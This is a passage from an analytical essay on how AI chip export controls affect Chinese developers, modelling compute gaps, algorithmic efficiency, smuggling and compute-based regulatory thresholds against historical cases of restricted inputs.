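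Chinese developers may find the November rule harder to adapt to. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Models released in the months after that will mostly have been trained before the deadline, so the effect on Chinese models may not be visible until late 2027. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei chips and publishes its GPU-hours, the figures will help show how well domestic chips can replace the ones it can no longer buy or rent.

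## Where does the comparison between AI compute and earlier inputs fail?

Chinese AI developers have responded to the chip controls much as people responded to earlier shortages. But AI compute differs from oil, gas, cotton and fertiliser, and some of the differences make a restriction weaker than the earlier cases suggest, while others make it stronger.

### A fifth of a growing supply

German factories in 2022 and Sri Lankan farmers in 2021 had less of the restricted input than the year before. AI developers under restriction usually have more. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), an estimate for the research group Epoch AI. A developer that always gets a fifth of its rival's compute will therefore reach the rival's present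 level, but later:

delay in years = ln(gap in compute) / ln(yearly growth of compute)

For a fivefold gap and 2.5-fold growth, the delay is 1.76 years, or about 21 months.

This assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same steady rate and that both use equally good methods. The growth figure also describes sales, whereas developers use all the chips they have accumulated. That matters little here, because Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that installed capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. Leading companies' compute grows faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a fivefold gap is a lead of only 14 months.

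If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same gap would mean a four-year delay. Slower growth is possible, since CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production now limits the expansion of AI computing. The gap may also change. If the restricted developer's compute doubled each year while its rival's grew 2.5-fold, the delay would lengthen by about three months every year.

Better methods shorten the delay, provided both sides get them at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, most of them between threefold and tenfold a year. The table adds these rates to the 2.5-fold growth in compute.

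| Gap in compute | Delay with no better methods, months | With methods improving 3-fold a year | With methods improving 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| 5-fold | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| 9-fold | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| 25-fold | 42 | 19 | 12 |

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that the United States as a whole has about nine times as much as China. The last row matches the difference in output between Nvidia and Huawei, which makes roughly 25 times less computing power, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

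For a 3.5-fold gap, the table gives a delay of five to seven months once methods improve. That is close to the observed lag of Chinese models, which DeepSeek put at three to six months and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts at six to nine. An ordinary delay could therefore explain the lag even if Chinese developers were no better than American ones at saving compute. The match is only a rough check, because the inputs are uncertain and developers have different shares of compute.

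AI compute differs from oil and gas in that its supply is growing, but Soviet users also had more computing every year, and the CIA measured their lag in years. Restricting a growing input rarely lowers output. It also puts less pressure on users to change their methods, since they can solve part of the problem by waiting.

### Using compute to save compute

AI researchers test ideas for saving compute by training models, which takes compute, whereas British engineers did not need American cotton to design a gin for Indian cotton. Restricting compute might therefore slow the inventions that would make up for the restriction.

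*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) finds that many algorithmic innovations need little compute. It uses the original papers to estimate how much compute went into the experiments behind 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute to test, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently.

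Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

These figures understate the compute that researchers used. They cover only the experiments in published papers, so they leave out failed ideas, and they mostly omit later tests of whether an idea still helps in large models. Half of the innovations may also account for more or less than half of the efficiency gain. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones earlier.

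Computing per innovation is rising about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If current trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is less than the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, so it would be a burden for a university but not for a large Chinese company.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs must be easy to substitute. The paper's estimate, based on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, is 2.58.

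Researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the latest models, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labor are used in fixed proportions.

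The two estimates have opposite implications for a developer that spends equal amounts on compute and researchers, then loses four fifths of its research compute. At an elasticity of 2.58, it loses 46% of its effective research effort and can recover by employing 2.2 times as many researchers. At an elasticity of zero, it loses 80%, and hiring more researchers would not help.

Even then, the developer can keep its pace of invention in the second model, which counts experiments relative to the size of the AI models being built. If the developer also trains models a fifth as large, it can run as many experiments as before, but its models will be less capable.

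The data are not enough to determine which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That assumption determines the number of experiments in the second model, which makes that model's result especially fragile. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, though the two figures may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive".

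AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which makes the restriction stronger. Whitfill and Wu describe a future in which an AI system can fully replace a human researcher:

research labour = human researchers + A × K / c

Here K is the compute available to run AI researchers, c is the compute each one needed at first, and A is algorithmic efficiency. A developer with a fifth of the chips can run a fifth as many AI researchers, whereas the extra staff who saved fuel in the tile factory did not run on fuel themselves.

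The formula also contains a partial remedy, since tripling A triples the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a second remedy, in which better technology also shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which might be the tighter limit.

Parrack suggests that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. If that relationship holds for larger gaps, a developer with a fifth of its rival's compute would do research at about 44% of the rival's speed. The estimate is informal and comes from an essay that argues for slowing AI research. But it shows why the 21-month delay could grow, since the calculation of that delay assumes that both sides' methods improve equally fast.

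The gap could widen even faster if AI progress became self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising.

### What happens when savings spread

When German households learned to use less gas, Germany gained if other Europeans learned it too, because that left more gas for German buyers. But an AI developer that shares a way to save compute can lose the advantage it had over its competitors.

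Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10. The smaller one finds a method that triples what each unit produces. Its 10 units now produce as much as 30 did before, and the gap shrinks from tenfold to 3.3-fold. If it publishes the method and the larger developer adopts it, the larger one has the equivalent of 300 units and the gap is tenfold again.

Smaller developers still gain in absolute terms when methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which each developer can do more with the compute it has. Large investors reach a new capability first, and by the time smaller ones follow, the large investors have moved further ahead. The spread of better methods therefore weakens a restriction meant to keep a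 particular capability out of a country's hands much more than it weakens one meant to preserve a lead.

The gap can even widen if only one side publishes. DeepSeek describes its methods in public reports, while the leading American companies keep many of theirs secret. If each side found a threefold gain and only the smaller developer published, the larger one could combine both gains, and a tenfold gap could grow to thirtyfold. In practice the gap would be smaller because gains from different methods overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that a set of improvements that should together have cut compute needs 21.7-fold actually cut them 7.9-fold.

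Gundlach and colleagues also question whether a published method helps everyone equally. They found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. If a published method multiplied a small developer's effective compute by three and a large developer's by four, a tenfold gap would become 13-fold. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results apply more to small laboratories than to DeepSeek, which trains models large enough to get most of the benefit.

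Publication helps followers as well. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. The inventions that a shortage prompts may also be the ones that rivals gain least from copying. DeepSeek's ways of coping with the H800's slow links are of little use to a developer whose chips have fast links, just as a better gin for Indian cotton did little for mills spinning American cotton.

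### Staying ahead and getting by

Germany could give up some ammonia production with little loss of GDP because its other industries carried on. Governments restrict AI chips largely to keep a lead over a rival, and a country that wants the most capable AI models cannot make up for weaker ones by producing more cars. A half-year delay may do little harm to a country's economy and still achieve the main aim of the restriction. This makes a restriction more effective than the small GDP losses in earlier cases suggest.

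The number of AI systems a country can run also depends closely on its chips. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left (8.5 units to 0.5). This assumes the United States does the research only once. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would fall to 15.

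The ninefold figure is uncertain. Freedom Frequency gives a ratio of about seven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and data on domestic production, reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which also implies a ratio of about seven.

A lead in an input doesn't guarantee a lead in what a government ultimately cares about, as Soviet military strength showed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China could likewise develop military technology that is competitive without being the best.

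The comparison between AI compute and earlier inputs fails mainly for uses where each side's success depends on beating the other, such as cyberattack and defence. Much of AI's value comes from uses that don't depend on having the best model. A factory that uses a model to schedule its machines gets the same benefit whether or not a better model exists abroad, unless its competitors have the better one. For these uses, the earlier cases remain a fair guide, and a country with older models may lose little.

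### Measuring capability without barrels or tonnes

Measuring input intensity requires a unit of output. Economists can measure grain in tonnes and GDP in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for what an AI model can do. The choice of measure also mattered for the Danish nitrogen quotas, which reduced the protein in the grain harvest much more than its weight, but it can change the conclusion much more in AI.

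*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability. It assumes that a model's position on the scale rises by k for each unit increase in the logarithm of its training compute, and by a further amount each year as methods improve. For the LLaMA models, k is 0.18 and the yearly improvement is 0.30, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of about e^(0.30/0.18), or fivefold, each year. Comparing the best algorithms instead of the most capable models gives an eightfold yearly gain.

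The result depends heavily on k. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and scores rise as fast as those figures imply. If k were 0.30 instead of 0.18, more of the rise would come from compute, and the yearly gain in efficiency would be only about 1.6-fold. An investigator could therefore attribute the same scores to either fast invention or heavy use of chips.

Tests also saturate, so the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer separate them. Scores on many tests follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On a typical curve, a tenfold increase in compute might raise a score from 50% to 88% in the middle of the range, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% near the top. As a test saturates, a developer with less compute seems to catch up even though the gap in compute is unchanged. This makes the link between compute and capability look weaker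 than it is.

One solution is to fix the output and measure the compute needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This avoids saturation, but it measures progress at a level of performance that developers passed long ago. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential when measured against one older method and be zero against another. A fixed test of writing or coding is also weak evidence about other work, so a saving in one use of AI may not hold in another.

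### Markets, engineers and rare earths

The Soviet case suggests that a restricted country may struggle to use even the technology it obtains. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer, with agencies sometimes outbidding each other. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is much better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing foreign technology and building on it. Local governments and companies in China have also stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, but the central government is trying to coordinate the competing provinces.

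Chinese companies also sell electronics all over the world, whereas Soviet computers rarely left the Eastern Bloc, so Soviet factories never got the large orders that manufacturers learn from. Chinese companies recruit engineers from ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the best chips. The Soviet Union could attract very few foreign engineers. China can also retaliate, as its restrictions on rare earths showed, while the Soviet Union had no comparable hold over Western chipmakers.

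All three differences suggest that export controls will do less damage to China than they did to the Soviet Union, but each has limits. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Geopolitics of AI*. Freedom Frequency notes that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers, partly because they offer more compute, so a shortage of chips may also cause China to lose researchers. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply, though each side can hurt the other.

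Chipmaking looks more like the Soviet case. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's output can grow even as this percentage falls, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Chinese developers can copy a published method within months, but they have no comparable shortcut for building advanced chip factories.

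### Old stocks and hidden chips

Time to adapt matters for compute as it did for kilns and cars. A ban on sales leaves developers with the chips they already own. If two developers start with equal stocks, and one can buy no more while the other's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the second will have only 1.6 times as much compute after six months. An observer might then conclude that the ban has failed, but the gap would reach fivefold after about 20 months.

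Leakage also matters as much as it did in the earlier cases. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

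If a third of the compute is missing from the official count, Chinese developers appear to get 50% more output from each unit than they do. Across Epoch AI's range, the overstatement would run from roughly 20% to 120%. Comparing efficiency using official sales could therefore show a large Chinese advantage that doesn't exist.

A small leak can matter a lot if it supplies the scarcest part. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that COCOM banned. Soviet factories used it to make quieter submarine propellers. Galeev and Sastry report that the Norwegian export licence described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japanese officials registered the machines as older models that were not banned.

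### Which computing counts?

Every rule has to define what it restricts, and people adjust to the definition, as American carmakers did with light trucks and Nvidia did with the H800. Current export rules focus on arithmetic speed, which is only part of what makes a chip useful. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the size and speed of the memory on Nvidia's best chips double only about every 3.3 years, less than half as fast as their arithmetic speed. Over ten years, arithmetic speed would grow about 130-fold and memory about eightfold. Memory, which limits much of the work of running models, therefore becomes scarcer relative to arithmetic speed, and a limit on arithmetic speed alone does not restrict memory.

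Some laws regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, the two models compared earlier. Llama is at almost four times the threshold and V3 is at a third of it, although V3 did at least as well on most of DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro, which took about three times as much arithmetic as V3, would be almost exactly at the threshold.

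As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to greater capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that required 10^25 operations in 2024 would require about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, well below a 10^25 threshold. Like COCOM's fixed limits on computers, a training threshold covers more as developers use more compute, but it also lets increasingly capable models fall below it. The AI Act allows for this, since the European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it.

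Developers can also shift compute to uses the law doesn't count. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, or use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions. Whether the counted total falls depends on whether regulators include the large model's training and the compute used to answer questions.

Barnett's two caps, one on chips and one on total operations, would each have blocked about half of the innovations, but they leave researchers very different room to adapt. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, enough for around 6,000 projects the size of the original Transformer study. A researcher limited in chips can wait longer for a result, while one limited in total operations must choose which experiments to drop.
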